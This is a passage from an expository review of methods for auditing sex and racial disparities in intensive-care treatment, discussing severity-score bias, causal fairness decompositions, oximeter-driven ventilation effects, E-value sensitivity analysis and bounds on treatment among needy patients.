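Preferences are harder to handle because hospital databases seldom record them. *Unequal Treatment* counts a choice as a preference only if the patient has a full and accurate understanding of the options. The closest record of a preference is often an order not to resuscitate, which may reflect the patient's wishes or the way a doctor presented the options. If doctors raise the subject sooner with women, adjusting for these orders removes part of the difference in care from the estimate. In *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* (2026), women were no more likely than men to have limits on life-sustaining treatment after adjustment for height, age, sedation and frailty.

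### Severity scores that mislead

Any adjustment should include severity of illness, but SOFA's points for vasopressors cause a problem here too. Even a low dose of norepinephrine gives a patient 3 points on the cardiovascular component, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* (2026). Suppose a man and a woman have the same low blood pressure and doctors start the drug only for him. He scores 3 and she scores 1. An auditor who matches patients on the score will compare her with a man who also didn't get the drug, and will miss the difference in treatment. The auditor should use a score from before the treatment decision or leave out the components that count treatment.

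Patients with the same severity score can also have different risks of death depending on their sex or race. In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026), women in MIMIC-IV generally died more often than men with equal scores on SOFA-2, an updated version of SOFA. In a study of 95,549 patients, *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found that Black patients died less often than White patients with equal SOFA scores. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that three common scores overestimated deaths in every group, most noticeably among African-American and Hispanic patients.

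Age accounts for part of the error in SOFA's predictions for Black and White patients. In one set of patients in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), SOFA predicted nearly equal death rates for Black and White patients, 13.6% and 13.7%, but the actual rates were 12.0% and 14.5%. Adding age changed the predictions to 13.4% and 14.2%, which were closer for both groups but still too high for Black patients.

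A score that overstates how ill Black patients are will make even-handed clinicians seem to undertreat them, while one that understates how ill women are will make real undertreatment of women look smaller than it is. A difference in death rates between groups with equal scores isn't enough to show that the score is inaccurate, because worse care for one group would also raise its death rate.

### Gaps within hospitals and between them

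Adjusting for the hospital removes any difference that arises because groups go to different hospitals. Suppose one hospital gives vasopressors to 60% of White patients in severe shock and another to 40%, and the rate for equally ill Black patients is 2 percentage points lower at each. If 30% of White patients and 70% of Black patients go to the second hospital, the overall rates are 54% and 44%. An audit that adjusts for the hospital reports a difference of 2 points, and one that ignores it reports 10. Both are correct, but the 2 points measure only differences in treatment within hospitals, while the 10 also include the effect of which hospital patients go to.

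Ben-Michael and colleagues show how much adjusting for differences in illness can matter. At 432 hospitals in three US states, they compared how often Black and White patients admitted for an emergency surgical condition died, had a complication or stayed unusually long.

| Adjusted for | Black patients' rate minus White patients' rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.1 points |
| Age and sex | +1.7 points |
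| All patient characteristics | +1.1 points |
| All patient characteristics, within hospitals | +0.4 points |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Black patients did worse than comparable White patients mainly because of differences between hospitals. These are differences in outcomes, but the same split applies to treatments.

### Studies of care in intensive care units

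Mohammed, Matos and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Invasive ICU Treatments Among Septic Patients*, studied who got ventilation, dialysis and vasopressors in MIMIC-IV. They kept 23,914 of the 32,971 stays that met the definition of sepsis. Among patients whose condition called for each treatment, they compared White patients with Asian, Black and Hispanic patients combined, over periods of one to four days. They adjusted for 50 characteristics.

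There was no overall difference in dialysis. On the first day, 50.1% of the minority group and 58.9% of White patients received vasopressors before adjustment, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.87. By the fourth day, the odds ratio was 0.95 and no longer significant. For ventilation on the first day, the result depended on the model. The odds ratio was 0.87 with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 1.01 with logistic regression. In the logistic regression, Black patients were more likely than White patients to get ventilation on the first day (odds ratio 1.16) but less likely over four days (0.86).

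The vasopressor result is less certain than its reported confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.94 suggests. The researchers calculated that interval by randomly splitting the same patients 100 times, which doesn't capture how much the result would vary with different patients. A rough calculation from the group sizes, 637 and 2,579, gives an interval of 0.73 to 1.04, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

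Mohammed and colleagues also adjusted for SOFA and its components. For treated patients, they used values from the day treatment began, so the score may already have included the vasopressor. That could help explain why their models predicted treatment so well, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97. They took this accuracy as a sign that little clinical confounding remained, but a score that includes the treatment can make predictions accurate even when confounding remains. They also adjusted for insurance and English proficiency. Among patients eligible for vasopressors on the first day, 32% of the minority group and 5% of White patients had limited English. If language barriers delay care, this adjustment removes that delay from the measured gap.

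Engoren and Arslanian-Engoren (2021) grouped 34,999 patients with sepsis by both sex and race and found that no group differed from White men in new ventilation or dialysis. This agrees with Mohammed and colleagues on dialysis but not on ventilation. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis*, which used data on about 17,000 patients from the multi-hospital eICU database, found that intensive care was similar across ethnic groups. Its evidence on vasopressors is weaker because eICU's drug records have gaps. Together, the three studies provide no consistent evidence of a racial difference in dialysis, and they leave ventilation and vasopressors unsettled.

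The largest recent study of sex differences is *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025). It covers 303,875 patients in all 81 Swedish intensive care units and adjusts for age and SAPS 3, a score of illness severity at admission.

| Women compared with men | Ventilation: odds ratio (95% interval) | Continuous dialysis: odds ratio (95% interval) |
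|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |
| Patients with sepsis | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) |

Among the 40,180 patients with sepsis, the difference in ventilation nearly disappears, so much of the overall gap must come from other conditions. The difference in dialysis remains, which could reflect unequal care or a score that mismeasures women's kidney function. Hägglöf and colleagues point out that if SAPS 3 understates how ill women are, the true gaps in treatment are wider than those reported. The registry data did not include decisions to limit treatment, which the same team has since examined in Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit*.

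Smaller or unadjusted studies also show more intensive treatment in men, but they add little evidence. In *Age- and Sex-Related Outcomes in Patients with Sepsis or Septic Shock* (2026), 47.6% of men and 36.2% of women at one centre had dialysis, although their severity scores were similar. In *Sex differences in sepsis outcomes across the lifespan* (2025), 28.8% of German men with sepsis and 21.1% of women were ventilated, but the women were almost four years older on average and more often needed nursing care before they fell ill. The Swedish study has no data on vasopressors, and O'Brien and Schrock had no severity score, so it is still unclear whether equally ill women get fewer vasopressors.

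### How certain a gap is

Hourly records from the same patient resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent records. If 1,000 patients each have 72 hourly records with a correlation of 0.5, the 72,000 records carry about as much information as 72,000 / (1 + 71 × 0.5), or 1,970, independent ones. Patients in the same hospital also resemble one another. An auditor can allow for these similarities by resampling whole patients, or whole hospitals if there are many, and recalculating the gap between groups each time.

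Testing many groups produces false alarms. Mohammed and colleagues estimated 96 odds ratios, covering three treatments, four periods, one combined and three separate minority groups, and two models. If there were no real differences, about five would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last p-value at or below its threshold, and every smaller one, count as significant. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.30, one result is significant under Bonferroni and four are under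 Benjamini–Hochberg. A simpler approach is to name one main comparison before seeing the data.

Published p-values also need checking. Engoren and Arslanian-Engoren report that Asian women had the lowest adjusted death rate, with an odds ratio of 0.656 and p < 0.001. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.385 to 1.118, which includes 1 and implies a p-value of about 0.12.

A study that finds no gap may have been too small to find one. For a treatment that a share p of patients get, the smallest difference that a study of n₁ and n₂ patients has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

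> 2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The table applies this to the 23,914 stays that Mohammed and colleagues kept, for a treatment that half of patients get.

| Comparison | Number in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 2,520 and 19,565 | 3.0 points |
| Hispanic and White patients | 1,038 and 19,565 | 4.5 points |
| Asian and White patients | 791 and 19,565 | 5.1 points |
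| Black women and White men | 1,373 and 11,551 | 4.0 points |
| Asian women and White men | 311 and 11,551 | 8.0 points |

These figures are the smallest gaps an audit could detect in the best case. Limiting the comparison to patients eligible for vasopressors on the first day raises the smallest detectable gap for all minority patients combined to about 6 points, as large as the whole unexplained difference in the invented hospital. A Bonferroni correction for 96 tests would raise the smallest detectable gap between Black and White patients from 3.0 to 4.6 points, and uneven weights would raise it further by shrinking the effective sample. When an audit finds no significant gap, its confidence interval shows how large a gap could still exist. The Swedish interval for ventilation in sepsis, 0.93 to 1.01, is consistent with only a small gap.

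## Tracing how sex or race reaches the treatment decision

An adjusted gap near zero, like the Swedish figure for ventilation in sepsis, may mean that clinicians treat women and men alike, or that two differences in care cancel each other out. A large gap can also have very different causes. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with an example based on admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men are 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in.

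In one version, the university ignores gender, but 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments and the rest apply to arts departments. Science departments accept 80% of applicants and arts departments accept 10%. In the other version, the choice of department doesn't affect admission, and the university accepts 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap in acceptance rates is 14 percentage points in both versions, but only the second university favours men. To tell such cases apart, an auditor has to identify each route that could link sex or race to a treatment decision and measure it separately.

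### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model* is a template for drawing those routes. It is a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. The auditor sorts the recorded variables into four sets:

- the **group**, such as race or sex;
- **background factors**, which are associated with the group but not caused by it, such as age;
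- **intermediate factors**, which the group may influence, such as chronic illness and severity on arrival;
- the **decision**, such as whether clinicians give a vasopressor.

The group and the background factors each have arrows to the intermediate factors and to the decision, and the intermediate factors have an arrow to the decision. A double-headed arrow joins the group and the background factors because they may share historical or social causes, even though neither causes the other.

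The *direct effect* follows the arrow from the group straight to the decision. The *indirect effect* goes through the intermediate factors, for example when worse access to care leaves Black patients sicker on arrival and sicker patients get more treatment. The *spurious effect* goes through the background factors. It is called spurious because the group does not cause this part of the gap, though the difference in treatment is real.

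The main assumptions come from leaving arrows out of the diagram. For example, it has no unrecorded factor with arrows to both severity and treatment.

### Three effects that cancel

In a hypothetical hospital, clinicians give a vasopressor to 20% of White patients who are under 65 and moderately ill. The rate is 40 percentage points higher for patients in severe shock, 10 points lower for those 65 or older, and 6 points lower for Black patients than for White patients of the same age and severity. Black patients tend to be younger (40% are 65 or older, compared with 60% of White patients) and sicker (in both age groups, 40% are in severe shock, compared with 30% of White patients).

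The auditor starts with Black patients as they are and replaces one feature at a time with its equivalent among White patients.

| Treatment rates | Severity | Ages | Patients given a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients' | Black patients' | Black patients' | 26% |
| White patients' | Black patients' | Black patients' | 32% |
| White patients' | White patients' | Black patients' | 28% |
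| White patients' | White patients' | White patients' | 26% |

The direct effect is +6 percentage points, the indirect effect −4 and the spurious effect −2, measured as White patients' treatment rate minus Black patients' rate. These effects add up to zero, so the raw rates are identical even though clinicians treat every kind of Black patient 6 percentage points less often than comparable White patients.

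Each row of the table comes from one formula, with z for the background factors and w for the intermediate ones:

> Σ P(treated | group 1, z, w) × P(w | group 2, z) × P(z | group 3)

The treatment rates come from group 1, the severity from group 2 and the ages from group 3. The first replacement applies White patients' policy to Black patients' states, so it is the cross-group comparison. The direct effect therefore equals the unexplained difference if the state contains exactly the background and intermediate factors. The standard fairness model also splits the explained part, here −6 points, into −4 points from severity and −2 points from age.

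The order of the replacements doesn't matter in this example because each factor changes the treatment rate by a fixed amount, but it would matter if, for example, clinicians undertreated Black patients only in severe shock. A direct effect, like any unexplained difference, does not prove discrimination.

### What "the effect of race" can mean

Some statisticians object to calling race a cause because they think a cause must be something one could change, at least in principle, and nobody can assign a patient a different race. On this view, the question of what treatment a Black woman "would have received if she were White" has no clear meaning. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a reply, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can change it.

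Another reply is to study the decision-maker instead of the patient. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) explains that many studies define the effect as the difference between how one person would respond to someone of one race and to someone of another. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians fictitious patients. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind in which clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with the same symptoms. A third approach treats race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of separate features such as name and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary one at a time.

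The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object that these designs hold constant some of the things that make up race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, give the example of a job applicant who attended Howard University, a historically Black university. If a researcher changes the applicant's race to White but leaves the university the same, the social meaning of that line of the résumé also changes, so the researcher hasn't changed race alone.

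Mossé and colleagues argue that race can be a cause in the way that a colour can. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, even though nobody can make the object stop being red while keeping it crimson. On this view, researchers must state which underlying features change along with race. Leavitt argues that there are many well-defined effects of race and that researchers have to choose among them. In one election experiment, he found that Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were equal, but did when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

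An auditor working from hospital records can avoid part of this dispute by asking about changes in care. For the direct effect, the auditor can ask what would have happened if clinicians had treated these Black patients as they usually treat White patients in the same recorded state. For the indirect effect, the auditor can ask how the treatment gap would change if Black patients arrived no sicker than White patients. *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* uses similar hypothetical changes to study racial gaps in the review of American research grants. Neither question requires changing anyone's race, but the answers still depend on the diagram being right.

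### Oximeter readings and ventilation

Zhang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a single path in intensive care, examining how racial differences in oxygen readings affect invasive ventilation. They used 37,222 admissions from eICU and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV. Every stay lasted at least 24 hours and included an oximeter reading followed within five minutes by an arterial measurement.

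The researchers used age, sex and health before intensive care as background factors. They split the intermediate factors into two sets, V and W. V contains the oximeter readings, the arterial measurements and the difference between them. W contains other measurements after admission, such as lactate, creatinine and breathing rate. For each variable, they averaged the values up to the first ventilation, or up to discharge for patients who were never ventilated, giving more weight to recent values.

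A *path-specific effect* measures the influence that travels along one chosen route. Here the route runs from race to the oxygen readings and on to the outcome Y, which is either whether a patient was ventilated or for how long:

> E[Y(Black)] − E[Y(Black, V(White, W(Black)))]

The first term is the average outcome if every patient had the measurements and treatment expected for a Black patient with the same background. The second term changes only the oxygen readings, which become those expected for a White patient with the same background and the same other measurements. Zhang and colleagues estimate the second term from the records as:

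> Σ E[Y | Black, w, v, z] × P(v | White, w, z) × P(w | Black, z) × P(z)

From right to left, P(z) is how common each background is in the whole cohort. P(w | Black, z) is the distribution of the other measurements among Black patients with that background, and P(v | White, w, z) is the distribution of oxygen readings among White patients with the same background and measurements. E[Y | Black, w, v, z] is the average outcome for Black patients with those values. The researchers used a doubly robust estimator.

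| Effect through oxygen readings, Black relative to White patients | eICU (95% interval) | MIMIC-IV (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

Oximeters that overstate Black patients' blood oxygen would likely make ventilation less common, as in the first row. But the effect is only about two fewer ventilated patients per thousand in eICU and five fewer in MIMIC-IV.

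These small effects are less certain than their intervals imply. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data modelled on each database, with known true effects, its estimates were off by an average of about 0.3 points for eICU and 0.4 for MIMIC-IV. Those errors are about as large as the effects in the real data. The simulations also used 32,000 patients, whereas the MIMIC-IV cohort had only about 400 Black patients. The safest conclusion is that the readings had little effect on who was ventilated.

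The effect on duration is larger but hard to interpret. In both databases, Black patients had notably longer ventilation when the oximeter read 90% to 95% and was 10 to 20 points too high, which fits an effect of device error. However, Black patients also had notably longer ventilation among some patients whose readings were too low. V also includes patients' actual oxygen levels. If Black patients had lower oxygen levels than White patients with similar laboratory results, the extra hours might have been appropriate care. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MIMIC-IV result broadly fits reported racial differences in end-of-life care, but say it needs more investigation.

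They also estimated the effect without W, as an earlier study of oxygen treatment had done, and found that this could exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign. Suppose misleading oxygen readings lower Black patients' ventilation rate by 0.5 points, while more severe lung failure raises it by 2 points. Lung failure also lowers the readings, so an analysis that leaves out the other signs of lung failure, such as fast breathing, will attribute part of those 2 points to the readings. If it attributes half, the estimated effect will be an increase of 0.5 points instead of a decrease of 0.5.

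Including W solves this problem only if no unrecorded factor affects both W and V. This is a strong assumption in intensive care, because one illness can disturb both the oxygen readings and the laboratory results. For example, a pneumonia that is worse than the recorded background suggests would violate it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no estimate of this path would be accurate if W and V shared such a cause. Their analysis also covers only the first ventilation and does not model how measurements and treatment affect each other over time.

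### Disparities that begin before intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* applies the standard fairness model to deaths in hospital after admission to intensive care. The researchers compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients among 1,035,890 Australians, and African-American with White patients among 38,844 people in MIMIC-IV. A positive number in the table means the majority group died more often.

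| Death rate, majority minus minority | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Spurious: age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Indirect: chronic illness, diagnosis and severity | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The totals have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, but they also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. Among patients alike on all these factors, minority patients were more likely to survive.

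The researchers doubt that this survival advantage is biological, because it appeared in two unrelated populations and mainly in patients admitted for medical reasons rather than surgery. They suggest that poor access to primary care sends minority patients to intensive care with preventable and less deadly conditions. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for medical reasons and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and admission type, the survival advantage tended to be larger where Indigenous people's excess risk of admission was larger (correlation 0.45).

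On this account, much of the disparity arises before patients reach intensive care. The evidence is indirect, since differences in disease prevalence could also raise admissions. Severity scores that overstate how ill minority patients are, as SOFA may do for Black patients, would produce a similar survival advantage. The analysis also doesn't show that care inside the unit was equal, because the model omits the treatments patients received there.

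The line between spurious and indirect effects is also debatable. The diagram treats age at admission as a background factor that race does not influence. Yet the researchers attribute minority patients' younger age partly to chronic illness and poor access to care, which would make age an intermediate factor. Becoming critically ill younger is hardly an advantage, even if younger patients die less often. Socioeconomic status is also hard to classify. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, whether it is a background or an intermediate factor may depend on whether researchers measure it at birth or in adulthood.

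Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, extends the method to show how a gap develops over time. He followed 249,958 Australian intensive-care patients, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew for the first three weeks, then shrank, and after day 80 it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

That near-zero total combined large opposing effects. By day 50, worse health on admission had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, and this effect kept growing until day 180. Their younger age and the direct effect offset it. The model does not include whether patients live in a remote area, which Plečko warns could affect both their condition on admission and their survival. An auditor could study delays in treatment the same way by replacing time to death with time to the first vasopressor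 dose.

### Which paths are legitimate

Estimating the size of a path does not show whether it is fair. In American employment law, *business necessity* can allow an employer to use a factor that disadvantages one group if the factor is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim build the same idea into their method. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) makes clear that the user has to decide whether each effect is allowed. In medicine, there may be reasonable arguments for and against allowing an effect.

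| Path to the decision | Reason to accept it | Reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Sex affects body weight, which affects the volume of fluid | Guidelines base the dose on weight | A fixed volume might be just as good |
| Sex affects symptoms, which affect the speed of diagnosis | Clinicians can act only on the symptoms they see | They may be better at recognising men's symptoms |
| Poor access to care makes Black patients sicker, so they get more vasopressor | Sicker patients need the drug | Better access could have prevented the illness |
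| Skin pigment affects the oximeter reading, which affects ventilation | Clinicians had reason to trust the reading | The reading was wrong |

Physiology often justifies treating women and men differently, but not always, as the second row shows. Women having a heart attack can have different symptoms from men, which can lead clinicians to miss the diagnosis. Kashyap and colleagues therefore chose to reduce both the direct and the indirect effect of sex when they trained a model to predict heart attacks. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with the same symptoms, so for lupus the researchers focused on the direct effect. They based each choice on estimates from the data and published evidence about the disease. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter criterion, does not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable paths.

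The answer also depends on whose conduct the auditors are judging. If they are judging bedside decisions, they could reasonably accept the last two paths, because clinicians responded sensibly to the information they had. But they should not accept these paths when judging the hospital or the health system, because hospitals choose their oximeters and governments can improve access to primary care.

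An auditor who objects to several paths should not simply add their effects. In the invented hospital, clinicians undertreated Black patients by 6 points, while greater severity raised their treatment rate by 4. If poor access to care caused the greater severity, an auditor might object to both paths. Adding the effects would give a gap of only 2 points, as if being sicker made up for being undertreated.

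The auditor should therefore decide which paths to accept before seeing the results, give the reasons, and report the size of the effect through each path separately. A reader who disagrees about one path can still use the figures for the others.

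## Testing whether unrecorded severity explains a difference

In the invented hospital with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 70% of the men in severe shock and 60% of the women. Suppose they were also responding to a sign that nobody recorded, such as mottled skin. They treated 90% of the severely ill patients who had it and 40% of those who didn't, regardless of sex. If 60% of the severely ill men and 40% of the severely ill women had mottled skin, the treatment rates match the records exactly:

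> Men: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%
>
> Women: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

These clinicians were even-handed, and the missing sign accounts for the whole gap of 10 percentage points. Adjustment can't remove the gap, because the sign isn't in the records. A missing sign can also hide unequal care. If mottled skin were more common in the women, even-handed clinicians would treat women more often, so equal treatment rates would mean that women were undertreated.

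### How strong a hidden sign must be

An auditor can't measure a sign that is missing from the records, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the gap. This calculation is a *sensitivity analysis*. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a formula that needs only two ratios. The first, a, is how many times as common the sign is in men as in women. The second, b, is how many times as likely patients with the sign are to get the drug as patients without it. The sign can explain a ratio of treatment rates no larger than:

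> (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

The recorded ratio is 70/60, or 1.17. For mottled skin, a is 1.5 and b is 2.25, so the limit is 1.23 and the sign is strong enough. The formula also covers several hidden factors acting together, and their effect on treatment can differ between the sexes, in which case b is the larger of the two ratios. A sign that is less unevenly distributed has to affect treatment more:

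| How many times as common the sign is in men (a) | Smallest effect on treatment that could explain the gap (b) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.27 |

If both ratios are below 1.61, the sign can't explain the whole gap. This figure, called the *E-value*, equals R + √(R(R − 1)) for a recorded ratio R.

The E-value changes if the auditor counts untreated patients instead. In severe shock, 40% of the women and 30% of the men did not receive the drug. The ratio is 1.33, which gives an E-value of 2.0. The two ratios that the E-value refers to are now for lacking the sign and for going untreated. A sign that explains the whole gap has to meet the conditions for both treated and untreated patients, so the auditor should report both E-values.

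Allowing for chance makes the finding more fragile. With 400 severely ill men and 200 severely ill women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of treatment rates runs from 1.02 to 1.33. The E-value for the lower limit is only 1.18, so a fairly weak unrecorded sign of severity could make the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An auditor can judge whether a hidden sign of the required strength is plausible by comparing it with signs in the records. Suppose high lactate is 1.1 times as common in severely ill men as in severely ill women, and makes treatment 1.5 times as likely. A hidden sign would then have to be considerably stronger than lactate to explain the gap, even after accounting for everything in the records.

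*A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (Shen, Visoki and colleagues, 2024) presents a method specifically for gaps between groups. The paper applies it to the higher rate of suicidal thoughts among gay, lesbian and bisexual adolescents in the United States. Equalising parental support appeared to narrow the gap slightly, but hidden confounding could easily have produced that result.

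Sometimes it is enough to know in which direction a missing factor would change the result. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* had no socioeconomic data for its American patients, but its researchers reasoned that accounting for them would probably widen minority patients' survival advantage rather than explain it.

### Evidence that the records leave out severity

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, estimated how mechanical ventilation affected deaths in three intensive-care databases, from Boston, Amsterdam and Salzburg. They adjusted for age, sex, SOFA score and physiological measurements. In all three databases, ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it.

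Ventilation may harm some patients, but doctors usually have a strong reason to use it, and experts would reject the idea that it harms ventilated patients on average. The researchers therefore think the result is almost certainly a sign of confounding. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if nobody records it. Such patients are more likely both to go on a ventilator and to die.

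Hidden severity distorts a comparison of treatment rates between men and women only if it is more common in one sex among patients with the same recorded state. The ventilation result shows that important signs are missing from the recorded state, but not that men have them more often than women, so it doesn't show that the gaps in treatment are spurious.

### Asking clinicians to compare pairs of patients

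Any unrecorded sign that influenced a treatment decision must have been available to the clinician who made it, so Plečko and colleagues propose asking clinicians. Listing every unrecorded influence is hard, so the researchers would show the clinician two similar patients, one treated and one not, and ask why the decisions differed.

The invented hospital shows why this could work. Among the severely ill men, 77% of those who got a vasopressor had mottled skin, compared with 20% of those who didn't. If an auditor randomly pairs treated men with untreated ones, only the treated man has mottled skin in 62% of pairs, and only the untreated man has it in 5%. Since the two men in a pair look alike in the records, a clinician who remembers them has few other differences to cite.

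With dozens of recorded variables, exact matches are rare. The auditor can instead pair patients who had the same predicted probability of treatment, or choose pairs in which the treated patient looked healthier on every recorded measure. In the second kind of pair, the treated patient is often even more likely to have had an unrecorded reason for treatment. But if unrecorded and recorded severity are closely linked, the patient who looked healthier probably lacked the unrecorded sign too, and choosing such pairs can work worse than ordinary matching.

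Plečko and colleagues have tested this in a simulation based on MIMIC-III, but not yet with clinicians. They hid ten conditions mentioned in clinical notes and assumed that the expert could identify every relevant difference between two patients. Matched pairs revealed the hidden conditions more often than random pairs did.

They then studied real ventilation decisions, using the notes as a proxy for what clinicians knew. They matched 2,000 pairs of ventilated and unventilated patients and trained a language model to predict ventilation from the measurements and notes. For each condition that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes, they deleted the mentions and checked whether the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point.

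The researchers judged 17 of the 20 conditions they found most often to be clinically plausible, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Adjusting for these conditions did not significantly reduce the apparent harm from ventilation. The researchers suspect the notes were too incomplete for the adjustment to work, since doctors had documented even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients.

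In an audit by sex, an auditor who found an unrecorded sign would also have to measure how common it was in men and in women, perhaps by having staff record it for new patients. It would be sensible to hide the patients' sex when asking clinicians to explain their decisions, although those who treated the patients may remember it. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know all the reasons for their decisions. A doctor who unconsciously took women's symptoms less seriously might sincerely give a clinical reason, so an interview that suggests an innocent explanation for a difference in care can't rule out bias.

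### A bias that the E-value misses

A high E-value can be falsely reassuring. In Rhee's study of Korean stroke patients, most of one policy's apparent advantage over physicians disappeared after correction for patients' initial condition. Yet the policy had an E-value of 18.37, which, taken literally, means an unrecorded factor would need very large effects to explain the advantage.

The E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns factors missing from the data, and the initial severity of these strokes was recorded. The bias came from the reward, and Rhee calls it *reward-embedded confounding*. Correcting only the final reward turned the apparent gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. When the outcome was disability after one year instead of three months, the same kind of correction turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

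The figure of 18.37 is itself unreliable. The E-value formula takes a ratio, and a difference between two policies' rewards isn't one, so Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion. Other assumptions about the standard error gave 36 and 302. An auditor who measures women's and men's care against an optimised policy can't use an E-value to show that the policy is a good standard.

Rhee separately analyzed 44,974 of the registry's 129,033 patients by sex and age, estimating how much a statin prescription at discharge changed their disability on a scale from 0 to 6. The average improvement was almost the same in men (0.006 points) and women (0.007). In both sexes, statins seemed to help patients aged 65 to 74 and slightly harm those who were younger or older.

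Rhee attributes this odd age pattern to a lack of comparable patients. About 90% of patients got a statin, and only 22% had a 10% to 90% predicted probability of getting one. These estimates also lack the correction for initial condition that changed the main result. In a simpler regression on the same patients, the difference between the sexes was 0.165 points, more than a hundred times the difference between the two averages.

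Rhee found no evidence that the model would disadvantage either sex, but the estimates were too unstable to show whether it would. They were also estimates of the benefit of statins, not of what the learned policy would recommend for men and women.

### Treatment among patients who would die without it

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) asked what share of the patients who would die without a treatment received it, rather than whether patients with the same records got the same treatment. They call this share the *treatment rate among the needy*. A hospital that gives a drug to 60% of the White patients who would otherwise die, but only 40% of such Black patients, fails on this measure even if it treats both groups at the same overall rate.

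Nobody can observe this rate directly, because we can't know what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. Byun and colleagues use records from before the drug was available to estimate how likely patients with given characteristics were to die without it. They assume that this risk stayed the same after the drug became available, and that the patients who would die without it had the same mix of recorded characteristics as before.

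Even without assumptions about hidden severity, this information limits the possible answers. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and clinicians treat 50. At worst, they treated all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, so at least 40 of the 90 got the drug. At best, all 50 treated patients were among the 90. The treatment rate among the needy is therefore between 44% and 56%. In general, if a share t of patients get the drug and a share r would die without it:

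> lower bound = max(0, t + r − 1) / r
>
> upper bound = min(t, r) / r

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. If 50 of 100 patients would die and clinicians treat 50, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. But suppose the records divide the patients by age:

| | Patients | Would die untreated | Treated | Needy patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 to 40 |
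| Younger | 50 | 5 | 10 | 0 to 5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 35 to 45 |

The rate must now be between 70% and 90%. The range is narrower because we know which patients were at high risk, and it requires no assumption about what clinicians could see.

### The Paxlovid audit

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, using records of 87,584 eligible American outpatients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterwards.

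| | Deaths before Paxlovid | Later patients given Paxlovid |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 1.2% | 12.7% |
| Black patients | 1.7% | 8.1% |
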